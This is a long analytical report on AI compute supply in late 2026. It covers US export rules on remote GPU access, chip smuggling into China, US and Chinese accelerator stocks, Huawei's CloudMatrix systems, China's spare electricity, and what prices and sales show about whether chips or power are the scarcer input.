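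A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day after he spoke. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to bring the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that anyone who exports or transfers an advanced accelerator, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

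The rule treats computing as significant above a combined TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or roughly four or five GB200 racks. That allows small experiments but not training a large model. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings, because it applies to linked data centres as a group. It also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese company.

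The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless an American company will use them. Beijing wants to keep the H200s out of the mainland, but a Chinese company that hoped to install its allowance in Malaysia would now need American permission.

Chipmakers and packaging firms already had to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted data-centre chip. The rule also gives them fewer ways to show otherwise, which makes it harder for a company like Huawei to get dies from TSMC through an intermediary.

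Chinese companies have not lost all their rented computing yet. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A company can keep using an existing foreign cluster while it waits for a decision. The full effect on training should therefore appear during 2027, although Lau said the supply of computing abroad had already fallen. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the rule. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

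How much the Chinese companies rent is very uncertain, because the contracts are private and the accelerators, which belong to someone else, do not appear in Chinese import figures.

### Smuggled accelerators

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang had never before acknowledged that smugglers were taking the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

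The admission is strong evidence that smuggling happens, because it goes against Nvidia's interests by inviting stricter rules, but it doesn't show the scale. Huang spoke of computers rather than chips, which fits the way Nvidia sells. Most accelerators are already installed in servers when they leave the server maker, and a smuggler can divert a whole server through a company in a third country. Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, spoke of smuggling, intermediaries and remote access together, but only smuggling moves chips into China. Someone who adds up all reports of Chinese access to Nvidia hardware can easily count the same accelerators twice.

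The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought 10,000 to several hundred thousand accelerators into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Prices suggest that smuggling was not meeting demand by late 2026. One person told Reuters that a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan in mainland China at the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per accelerator, including the rest of the server. A server with Blackwell chips, which American law bars from China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

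### How China's stock compares with America's

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15% and everyone else 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even with continued smuggling and growing Chinese production. That would give the United States about five times China's computing power.

The estimate predates most of the events described here, but a rough calculation can extend it to the end of 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW for all accelerators sold by the end of 2025 implies a world stock of 15 to 25 million H100-equivalents, if each needs 1.2 to 2 kW including its share of the site's overhead. China's share of that stock may have been smaller than 15%. The AI Futures Project reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025 and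 estimates that the controls raised their computing costs by about 60%. On those figures, they would have bought less than a sixth as much computing power as American companies that year. The table therefore uses a share of 10% for the low estimate and 15% for the high one, then adds each source of supply in 2026.

| Accelerators in mainland China (millions of H100-equivalents) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
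| Held at the end of 2025 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Made by Huawei and other Chinese companies in 2026 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| H200s that Beijing has let in | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| RTX Pro 5500 cards | 0 | 0.9 |
| Smuggled in 2026 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **about 1.8** | **about 5.9** |

Several rows rest on assumptions. The domestic row includes the combined output of all other Chinese designers, which is assumed to be half of Huawei's. The graphics card row ranges from no deliveries to delivery of the full order, and the smuggling row is based on the assumption that 2026 resembled 2024.

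For the United States, memory provides a check. The HBM estimates by Chiam and colleagues imply that accelerator makers wanted about four billion gigabytes in 2026. At 192 GB each, that is enough for about 20 million Blackwell GPUs, or 50 million H100-equivalents. A more cautious figure for new accelerators worldwide is half that, or 25 million H100-equivalents, because some of the memory will go into chips that ship in 2027 and other designs do less computing per gigabyte. If American companies took three-quarters of these and already held three-quarters of the earlier stock, they would have 30 to 38 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

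The American stock is then between 6 and 16 times as large as the Chinese one. Adding all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would reduce the higher figure to about 12 and hardly change the lower one. The largest uncertainty is the size of China's existing stock in 2025. Counting rented accelerators for the country that uses them would narrow the gap further, but here they count towards the stock of the country or company that owns them.

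H100-equivalents overstate the Chinese total because they measure only arithmetic speed. Three million graphics cards can't do everything that 900,000 H100s can. Large training runs also depend on memory speed, the links between chips and software quality, and Nvidia's data-centre accelerators are ahead in most of these.

A country's total computing is also a poor guide to how much its best-equipped company has. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing and OpenAI 5–10%, while DeepSeek had barely 1%. If the Chinese government gathered most of the country's accelerators into one project, that project could rival a single American company, even though China's total stock was far smaller than America's. The Project expected China to start doing this in 2026. The orders by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent suggest that China's computing was still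 spread among competing companies that autumn.

### Whether Chinese factories can close the gap

Lau expects domestic suppliers to catch up in the long run and every Chinese developer to depend on them eventually. Tencent's executives also think the latest restrictions will speed this up by concentrating research on the domestic supply chain, 东方财富网 reports. The argument is plausible because Huawei now has guaranteed customers. When Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely, few wanted to adapt their software to Huawei's, and SMIC had fewer orders on which to improve its process.

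James goes further and argues that Chinese chips already dominate the Chinese market, so the H200 came too late for Nvidia. But a high market share doesn't show that Chinese buyers get enough chips. Huawei could have the entire market because its competitors are excluded, while its customers still wait for chips.

The CFR think tank expects the gap to widen because Nvidia is increasing both the number and the performance of its chips faster than Huawei can. In late 2025, it calculated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia that year, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. CFR wants the export controls to stay, and its forecast depends on SMIC improving slowly.

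Catching up would take China years even if its accelerator stock grew much faster than America's. If the American stock doubled every year and the Chinese stock tripled, a sixfold gap would close in between four and five years, and a sixteenfold gap in about seven. To triple its stock in 2027, China would need to add about 4 to 12 million H100-equivalents, more than ten times what its own factories were likely to make in 2026. Growth that fast would require large imports or breakthroughs in both lithography and memory.

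The AI Futures Project reaches similar dates by looking at the supply chain. It thinks China could make significant numbers of advanced chips on its own in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its controls as loosely as before, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly and extends them to key equipment and components. The group wants stricter enforcement, so the later date suits its argument. It also concedes that China would be in a strong position if the most important advances in AI came only in the 2030s.

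Beijing's import policy makes sense if the government cares more about the 2030s than about 2027, but in the meantime it deprives Chinese developers of a lot of computing power. If Reuters' sources were right about the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, those chips have more computing power than Huawei planned to produce in all of 2026.

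## The case that China's plentiful electricity makes up for weaker chips

A developer with spare electricity can make up for inefficient accelerators by using more of them. If each one does a third of the work of Nvidia's best, the developer can install three times as many, pay a bigger electricity bill and get the same total computing capacity. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) describe Huawei as doing this. They consider its systems' high power use "relevant but not a limiting factor in China".

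Others also describe China's electricity as plentiful but say little about chips. In *AI experts return from China stunned*, Roytburg (2025) reports that Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there treated energy as a "solved problem". David Fishman, who studies China's power industry, told Roytburg that the country uses data centres to "soak up oversupply" and could run idle coal plants if AI's demand for power grew faster than new supply.

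The claim that power does not limit Chinese developers is weaker than the claim that it makes up for their weaker chips. Patel and colleagues themselves say that China has "silicon constraints". Ma later published a translated article by Weijin Research, *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, which argues that inefficient chips cancel out the benefit of cheap electricity.

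### How much electricity China can spare

China's generating capacity grew by about 540 GW, or 16.1%, in 2025, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). American developers added 53 GW that year. China's growth then slowed, especially in solar, according to official figures in 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026).

| Generating capacity | End of 2025 | End of October 2026 | Increase |
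|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1,200 GW | 1,330 GW | 130 GW |
| Wind | 640 GW | 710 GW | 70 GW |
| Coal, hydro, nuclear, gas and other | 2,050 GW | 2,120 GW | 70 GW |
| Total | 3,890 GW | 4,160 GW | 270 GW |

As in the United States, capacity totals that include solar and wind overstate the power available. Solar and wind supplied 22% of China's electricity in 2025, according to its State Council, which means they ran at about 16% of capacity on average. At that rate, the 200 GW of solar and wind added in the first ten months of 2026 should produce about 32 GW on average.

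Demand is growing more slowly than capacity. China used 8,944 TWh from January to October, 3.7% more than a year earlier, according to 国家能源局's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), the energy regulator's monthly release. The average power plant ran for 2,406 hours in that period, a third of the time and 214 hours less than the year before. Part of that drop reflects the growing share of solar. But even without solar and wind, China has 1.7 times the capacity needed to meet average demand. The margin is much smaller on a hot summer evening, so Fishman's claim that China has at least twice the capacity it needs is probably too high if it counts solar and wind at full capacity.

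Data centres use little of this electricity. Internet data services, as the regulator classifies them, used 89.2 TWh in the ten months, about 1% of the total and an average of 12 GW. That was 40.8% more than a year earlier, but electric vehicle charging added twice as much demand. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* gives other estimates of data centres' consumption, ranging from 100 to 200 TWh for 2025, while E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* reports an estimate of 74.4 TWh for China and 256 TWh for the United States.

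The China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, expects computing's electricity use to grow by more than 100 TWh a year and reach 800 TWh by 2030, about 6% of national demand, 央视网 reported in September 2026. A hundred terawatt-hours a year is an average of about 11 GW, a third of the expected average output of the solar and wind plants that China added in ten months of 2026. Other users also need more power every year, but on these figures AI is unlikely to cause a national shortage before 2030.

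### Prices and discounts

Industrial electricity in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia costs about 30% less than on the coast, according to Weijin Research. In late 2025 local governments there began offering some large data centres further discounts of up to 50%, according to a Financial Times article summarised in Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). Only sites with Chinese chips qualified. Technology companies had complained about their electricity bills after Beijing stopped them from buying certain Nvidia chips. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) interprets the discounts as an attempt to exploit one of China's few advantages in AI infrastructure.

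The electricity discount is roughly large enough to offset the chips' lower efficiency. Wccftech, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese chips were 30–50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20. They would therefore use 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work, and halving the price of electricity would offset even a doubling in use.

Against Nvidia's better chips, it isn't enough. Weijin Research estimates that a Huawei system uses 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation as Nvidia's GB200 rack. With discounts, the Chinese site pays less than 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) per kilowatt-hour, compared with 9.1 cents for American industry. Electricity per calculation therefore costs about 1.4 times as much in China:

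2.3 × (5.6 ÷ 9.1) ≈ 1.4

The translated article at one point turns this into "140% more", but the correct figure is about 40% more.

Possibly few operators pay as little as 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Weijin Research also puts the annual electricity bill of a typical one-gigawatt Chinese data centre at 8–9 billion yuan, which implies a price of 0.9 to 1 yuan per kilowatt-hour if the site draws its full gigawatt all year. Electricity used for cooling, in addition to that gigawatt, could explain only part of the difference.

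Still, electricity costs matter little to a company that is short of chips. Electricity makes up about 7% of the annual cost of an American GB200 site, so paying 40% more for it would raise the total by about 3%. At 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour, electricity per calculation would cost 2.8 times as much as in the United States, and the total would rise by 13%. These figures are rough because Chinese hardware has different prices, but Tencent or ByteDance could easily afford either increase. The discounts help Huawei compete with Nvidia for customers but do not help it make more chips.

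### How CloudMatrix 384 works

CloudMatrix 384 is the usual example of using more electricity to make up for weaker chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei's engineers and the startup SiliconFlow, describes the system. The system combines 384 Ascend 910C accelerators with 192 ordinary processors and fills 16 racks. Twelve racks hold 32 accelerators each, and the other four hold only network switches. Each accelerator contains two logic dies and eight stacks of memory.

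In most clusters, links within a server are much faster than links between servers. In CloudMatrix, an accelerator loses less than 3% of its bandwidth when it communicates with one in another server, and the delay grows by less than a millionth of a second. Software can therefore treat all 384 accelerators almost as one machine.

Copper cables can't carry signals this fast over such distances, so Huawei uses optical fibre. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers, the parts that convert electrical signals into light and back. The distances within Nvidia's GB200 rack are short enough to connect its 72 GPUs with copper, which needs less power. In 2022 Nvidia announced an optical system with 256 H100s but dropped it because it was expensive, unreliable and power-hungry. Huawei had more reason to accept those drawbacks because its chips were weaker, so it needed to combine more of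 them, and its customers had electricity to spare.

The table compares CloudMatrix with a GB200 rack, using the estimates by Patel and colleagues and by Weijin Research. The last column divides each ratio by the number of accelerators.

| CloudMatrix 384 relative to a GB200 rack | Whole system | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators | 5.3 times | – |
| 16-bit calculations per second | 1.7 times | 0.31 times |
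| Memory capacity | 3.6 times | 0.68 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times | 0.39 times |
| Power | 3.9–4.1 times | 0.73–0.77 times |

CloudMatrix draws about 560 to 600 kW, against roughly 146 kW for Nvidia's rack. Counting each chip's share of its system's power, an Ascend 910C draws about three-quarters as much as one of Nvidia's GPUs but does less than a third as many calculations, so CloudMatrix needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much power per calculation.

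The comparison uses 16-bit numbers, which favours Huawei. *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*, from heise online, notes that Nvidia's rack is even faster with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use to run finished models. Zuo and colleagues say the Ascend chip supports 8-bit calculations, but they list no 4-bit format.

Zuo and colleagues tested the system on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Each layer of the model contains 256 "experts", separate blocks of parameters, and each token (a word or part of one) uses only eight of them. Huawei spread the experts over 320 dies, with one on each, so every token has to be sent to the dies that hold its experts and back, and a slow network would leave the dies idle.

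Each accelerator produced 1,943 tokens per second when writing answers, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. DeepSeek had reported an average of 1,850 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. When Huawei required less than 15 milliseconds between tokens, output fell to 538 per second. The 1,943 figure is good for a chip with about 80% of an H100's arithmetic speed. But Huawei compared its own controlled test with the average of a working service, and the H800 is much slower than a GB200. Zuo and colleagues also measure efficiency in tokens per unit of computing capacity, which leaves out electricity.

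### Larger systems since CloudMatrix

Huawei's successors to CloudMatrix, the Atlas 950 and 960, combine many more accelerators. Weijin Research reports that they surpass Nvidia's systems in total computing, memory and bandwidth, but that Huawei has not disclosed their power efficiency. Weijin expects little improvement in the energy used per calculation, because Chinese factories still use older manufacturing processes.

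Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia work out to about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, compared with about 540 for CloudMatrix and about 1,250 for a GB200 rack. The estimates are too uncertain to show that Huawei's efficiency has fallen, but they don't suggest a large improvement.

The size of a system is also a poor measure of national computing power. If Huawei makes 600,000 accelerators in a year, their combined speed is much the same whether it groups them by the hundred or by the thousand. Larger groups can train or run a large model more efficiently, but each one leaves fewer accelerators for other users.

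### What it takes to match an American data centre

To match the arithmetic throughput of one GB200 rack, a Chinese developer needs about 230 Ascend 910Cs, or 3.2 for each Nvidia GPU in the rack. The Ascend chips contain 460 logic dies and more than 1,800 memory stacks. They draw about 340 to 360 kW, which is about 200 kW more than the GB200 rack.

The number of Ascends needed to match one GPU depends on the work. Generating answers is often limited by memory bandwidth, and matching one GPU's bandwidth takes only about 2.5 Ascends. Matching its memory capacity takes 1.5. CloudMatrix therefore replaces GPUs better for running finished models than for training them, because training needs more arithmetic.

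At 2.4 kW per GPU, a one-gigawatt American site can power about 410,000 GB200 GPUs.

| To match the arithmetic of a 1 GW GB200 site | Needed in China | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | about 2.5 GW | about 1.5 GW more than the American site |
| Ascend 910Cs | about 1.3 million | Huawei's reported plan for 2026 was 600,000 |
| Memory stacks | about 10.5 million | Huawei had stockpiled an estimated 13 million |

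China could supply the extra 1.5 GW with about two weeks' worth of its new solar and wind plants, if batteries or other plants covered the hours without sun or wind. Huawei would need more than two years to make the accelerators at its planned rate for 2026. One campus of this size would also use up four-fifths of the memory that Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei had bought, mainly from Samsung, before the export ban.

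According to the University of Washington, SMIC could make enough logic dies for millions of 910Cs a year, which would leave memory as the tighter limit. If so, better chip designs would help less than it seems unless they also needed less memory, and extra electricity would not increase the supply of either dies or memory.

### Where power still gets in the way

Data centres account for 1% of national electricity demand, but a much larger share of demand growth in some places. In Gui'an, a computing hub in Guizhou, they used 3.37 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier, and accounted for more than 60% of the growth in local demand, according to 央视网's *从前10个月全社会用电量“增”透视中国经济向稳向新行 数字经济正成为新引擎* (2026). Even in Jiangsu, a large industrial province on the coast, they accounted for more than 30% of the growth in October. Local lines and substations could reach capacity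 long before the country runs short of power.

Much of China's spare power is also far from its big cities. Hainan prefecture in Qinghai, on the Tibetan plateau, generated 47.7 TWh in 2025 and used only 1.7 TWh, 每日经济新闻 reports. China has 46 long-distance ultra-high-voltage lines and can send 370 GW between provinces, according to S&P Global. That capacity is less than a third of the country's average demand, and factories and households compete for it.

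Since 2022 the government has therefore encouraged companies to build data centres near the power plants, under a policy called "East Data, West Compute". Training and other work that can wait is done in the west, while services that need quick responses stay near their users. By July 2026 more than 85% of China's AI computing capacity was in designated hubs and development zones, some of which are in the east.

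Distance matters less for chatbots than this division suggests. A signal takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 1,500 km through optical fibre and back, a delay users would hardly notice when CloudMatrix took up to 50 milliseconds to produce a token. Distance is a bigger problem for financial trading, or for companies that must move huge amounts of data.

Remote sites also have to find customers. In Hainan, 17 registered projects will together use about 1 TWh a year when they are finished, an average of 114 MW, which is less than a single large American site uses. One company there expects its electricity to cost 30% less than elsewhere, partly because the cold climate reduces the need for cooling. If electricity is about 7% of total cost, as at an American site, this saves about 2% of the total. A remote data centre whose accelerators were idle for 3% more of the time would lose more than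 it saved, and a country short of accelerators can't easily replace the lost work.

Official figures do not show how common this is, because they count installed equipment whether or not anyone is using it. China reported 2.45 million petaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of July, equal to about 2.5 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit calculations. The University of Washington adds that the state gives its favoured laboratories priority on the national computing network, so some accelerators may not go to the companies that would use them best.

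Government rules can restrict power even where there is plenty of it. In August 2026 Inner Mongolia promised land, green electricity and energy-use quotas to very large data centres that use Chinese chips, 东方财富网 reports, which suggests that some projects might not get a quota. Wang Hongzhi, head of the national energy regulator, has also said that urgent computing should get a stable supply, while work that can wait should adjust to the needs of the grid (王, 2026, *今年上半年全社会用电量同比增长5.3%*). Operators of training clusters may therefore have to slow down when demand peaks, much like the data centres in Texas that agreed to cut their consumption.

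Carbon Brief lists another constraint, rules that cap power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. The Hainan sites have a PUE of about 1.1, so cooling and other overheads add about a tenth to the computing equipment's electricity use. But PUE doesn't measure how much work the chips do. A well-cooled building full of inefficient accelerators can easily meet the limit, so the rules do little to discourage using more electricity to make up for weaker chips, as CloudMatrix does.

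### What more chips would change

An Ascend 910C needs about 2 kW, including its share of the system and the cooling, so Huawei's planned output for 2026 would need only about 1.2 GW. Even ten times that output would need 12 GW a year, close to the growth that the China Electricity Council already expects from computing. In the United States, Berkeley Lab expects the average draw of data centres to grow by 8.7 GW a year, which is less than those chips would need.

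Cheap power would let China put a breakthrough in chipmaking to use quickly, without waiting years for grid connections. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, expects Chinese output to rise. In August 2026 he told the newsletter Faster, Please! that American companies produced about 20 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, but that the ratio could fall to eight by 2028, when China might meet a third of its own demand. He added that the ratio depends on whether one counts chips, the power they draw or the calculations they can do. Counting power overstates China's position because its chips draw more power for the same work.

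If China matched the roughly 19 million H100-equivalents that American companies may have acquired in 2026, electricity would become a serious problem there too. China would need about 24 million 910Cs a year, which would draw almost 50 GW. Its total electricity demand grew by an average of about 44 GW in the year to October 2026, so these chips would more than double that growth. Accelerators as efficient as Nvidia's would cut the extra demand by more than half, so Chinese engineers would have a strong reason to save power.

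## What quantities, prices and company behaviour show about which input is scarcer

Most people who say that chips or power are scarce stand to gain if others believe them. Sales volumes, prices and how companies spend their own money are better evidence, though none of these is conclusive alone.

### Converting chip sales into gigawatts

Power is the binding constraint if factories sell more accelerators than operators can connect, whereas accelerators are the constraint if powered buildings stand empty. To compare chip sales with power supply, Epoch AI converts chips into gigawatts. It multiplies the number of each chip sold by its rated power, which is the most the chip can draw for a sustained period, and then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. This gives about 30 GW for all the chips sold through 2025.

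Epoch AI also describes the 30 GW as the power capacity of the world's AI data centres, which is misleading. Epoch AI calculated the figure from chip sales, so it is the power those chips would need, whether or not anyone has plugged them in. The Berkeley Lab forecast by Smith and colleagues has the same problem, so neither figure can show whether power supply kept up with chip supply.

A comparison for 2025 depends heavily on the overhead. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 6.8 GW of rated chip power sold between October 2024 and September 2025. If installation takes about three months, these chips should have started running during 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the United States' share of all AI computing power sold since 2022 at 72%, and the American column in the table is based on the assumption that the country received the same share of these chips.

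| Overhead multiplier | Basis | Power needed worldwide | Power needed in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | reference designs for GB200 sites | 17 GW | 12 GW |
| 2 | rough figure for AI data centres in general | 14 GW | 10 GW |
| 1.5 | Meta's 150 MW site, without most of its cooling | 10 GW | 7 GW |

The middle figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which says a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The lowest is the 1.8 kW that Meta budgeted per GPU divided by the chip's rated 1.2 kW. This figure is too low for a whole building, but it shows how much power an operator can save by capping each GPU below its rated power, as Meta did.

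Suppose that operators around the world connected 12 GW of new AI data centres in 2025. They would have been 5 GW short of power with a multiplier of 2.5, but would have had about 2 GW to spare with a multiplier of 1.5. Whether power appears scarce therefore depends on the multiplier. The sales estimates are also uncertain, since the true number for a given chip could easily differ from the estimate by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

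It is harder to establish how much power operators actually connected. Epoch AI tracks individual sites with satellite images and permits, but in September 2026 its database covered only about 44% of the world's AI computing, according to its *AI data centers*. A few companies have disclosed their totals, including OpenAI, whose data centres had 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Slow grid connections evidently did not stop one of the largest customers from tripling its capacity in a year, although smaller ones may have fared worse.

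Some chips are always waiting to be installed, even when nothing is in short supply. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 alone needed about 5 GW at a multiplier of 2.5, so several gigawatts' worth of idle chips would be normal. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. A worsening power shortage should have lengthened installation times, unless CoreWeave was delaying deliveries until its buildings were ready.

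### How fast the chips' demand for power is growing

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so the electrical power needed by each quarter's chips should grow about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). This is fairly close to the sales data, which show that the rated power of chips sold roughly doubled between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025.

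At that rate, the chips sold in the year to September 2026 would need 18 to 31 GW, depending on the multiplier, and the American share would be 13 to 22 GW. If average draw is 60–80% of capacity, the highest American estimate implies 13 to 18 GW of extra average demand, nearly as much as all the American power plants planned for 2026 would generate. Even if chips were scarcer than power in 2026, power could become the limit soon after, because builders would have to add 80% more of it every year to keep up.

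Growth may have slowed further during 2026, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It could also be a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July. Slower sales growth would not be evidence of which input is scarcer, because it could result from a chip shortage or from customers having nowhere to put more chips.

Google's TPU shipments are clearer evidence. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, with twice the total computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If each used 960 watts, the rating of the seventh-generation TPU, the chips alone would need about 0.77 GW. Customers took twice as much computing power as soon as Broadcom could deliver it, which suggests that chip supply had been limiting them, though they may have put some of the TPUs in storage.

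The same method gives a much smaller number for China. Huawei's accelerators and Nvidia's H20s made up about 0.8 GW of the 6.8 GW of rated chip power, so they needed about 1.9 GW with all overheads. The Chinese energy regulator's figures imply that internet data services drew 3.5 GW more on average in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier. The periods only partly overlap, and much of that growth had nothing to do with AI or came from chips missing from Epoch AI's data. Still, the increase in electricity supplied to Chinese data centres was more than a year's known supply of accelerators could use, so there is no sign of a large stock of chips waiting for power.

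### Why rising rents do not identify the shortage

Accelerators normally become cheaper to rent as better ones appear. But Chiam and colleagues report that in March 2026, on-demand prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. They asked every small cloud company they knew for a modest cluster and found that all capacity was taken. By May, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI.

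Anthropic's deal with xAI was far larger. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Counting only Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, more than twice the $2.40 that Newkirk and colleagues assumed. The real price must be lower because the deal also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium.

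These prices show that powered compute was scarce, but not whether chips or power were the limit, because a customer who rents a GPU-hour pays for the chip, the building and the electricity together. If demand rises while the number of running accelerators stays at 66,700, the rent rises by the same amount whether the operator has another 13,300 chips in a warehouse or 25 MW of unused power.

Separate prices for power and chips would be more informative. If power were the constraint, companies would bid up the price of empty buildings with a grid connection, and uninstalled chips would sell at a discount. If chips were the constraint, both prices would move the other way.

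Power and accelerators both seem to be expensive in the United States. A place in the queue for gas turbines sells at a premium, and PJM's capacity auctions have reached their price cap three times in a row. Memory prices have also risen sharply, and TSMC rations its wafers instead of charging what customers would pay. We can't tell which input is scarcer by comparing their prices, because the auction cap and TSMC's pricing both hold prices down.

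Rising rental prices for Hopper chips, such as the H100, are weak evidence that accelerators were the tighter constraint. By Epoch AI's figures, a Blackwell B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100 for 1.7 times the rated power. An operator with a fixed power supply and plenty of B200s should therefore replace its H100s, because it could do about 50% more work with the same electricity. If operators kept their H100s because they couldn't get enough B200s, chips were the limit. But replacing them can take months of construction, including new liquid cooling, so an operator might keep old chips running even with new ones in storage.

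Prices in China are much easier to interpret because chips became more expensive while electricity became cheaper. A server with eight H200s cost about three times as much in October 2026 as a year earlier, while local governments had been offering data centres discounts of up to half on their electricity. Chinese chips are also expensive relative to their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei Ascend 910C costs $20,000 and has 77% of an H100's computing power, or $26,000 per H100-equivalent. Blackwell GPUs cost $15,000 to $17,000 per H100-equivalent. Huawei could charge more partly because export controls exclude its strongest competitor, but that pricing power also results from restricted supply.

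Rents may keep rising even if chip production grows quickly. Epoch AI reported in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because newer chips have better memory and links. If rents still rose, demand must have grown even faster. Epoch AI had warned in May that demand for long agentic tasks was outgrowing supply, and it expected the most capable models to become more expensive as a result.

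### What companies pay extra for

Microsoft's unplugged chips are direct evidence that power or buildings were short at that company in 2025. The premiums that developers pay for fast power are evidence about later years, because a company that orders gas engines for delivery in two years must expect to have accelerators for them to power by then. The 75 GW of generator orders that Holbrook and colleagues count therefore show that developers expect power to be a serious constraint in the late 2020s, but not that power was scarcer than accelerators in 2026.

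Prepayments for chips likewise suggest that a company expects accelerators to be scarce. A company that expects both accelerators and power to be scarce will pay extra for both and try to have them arrive together. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it arranged to lease more than 1 GW of TPU systems from one set of investors and 1.43 GW of data-centre capacity from another. The Colossus deal let Anthropic rent a finished site, so it did not have to wait for either input. That deal did not add to the world's supply, because the computing capacity Anthropic gained was capacity xAI gave up.

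Companies in China pay extra mainly for hardware, as Tencent's prepayments and the prices of smuggled servers show. Some may also pay for a quicker grid connection in a crowded coastal province, but China has nothing like the American market in rented turbines.

### The October 2026 earnings calls

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An input that limits all five companies would therefore limit most of the industry.

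In autumn 2025, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had named power as the scarce input. The remarks reported from October 2026 are less specific. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy told investors Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that he had already said customers had booked Amazon's capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027. Both remarks describe a shortage of powered compute without identifying which input is missing.

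One chip every 14 seconds is about 2.3 million chips a year. If all of these were Amazon's own Trainium2, rated at 500 watts, they would need 2.8 GW with overheads. If all were B200s, they would need 6.8 GW. Amazon was therefore finding several gigawatts of new power a year, so electricity was probably available to it at some price, though it could still have arrived late.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received 575,000 Trainium2 chips in the third quarter of 2025, which is also one every 14 seconds, not counting Nvidia chips. If that is right, Amazon was installing no more chips than a year earlier, and its extra computing power came from better ones. But Epoch AI is less confident in its Trainium figures than in its figures for any other chip designer, so the comparison may be wrong.

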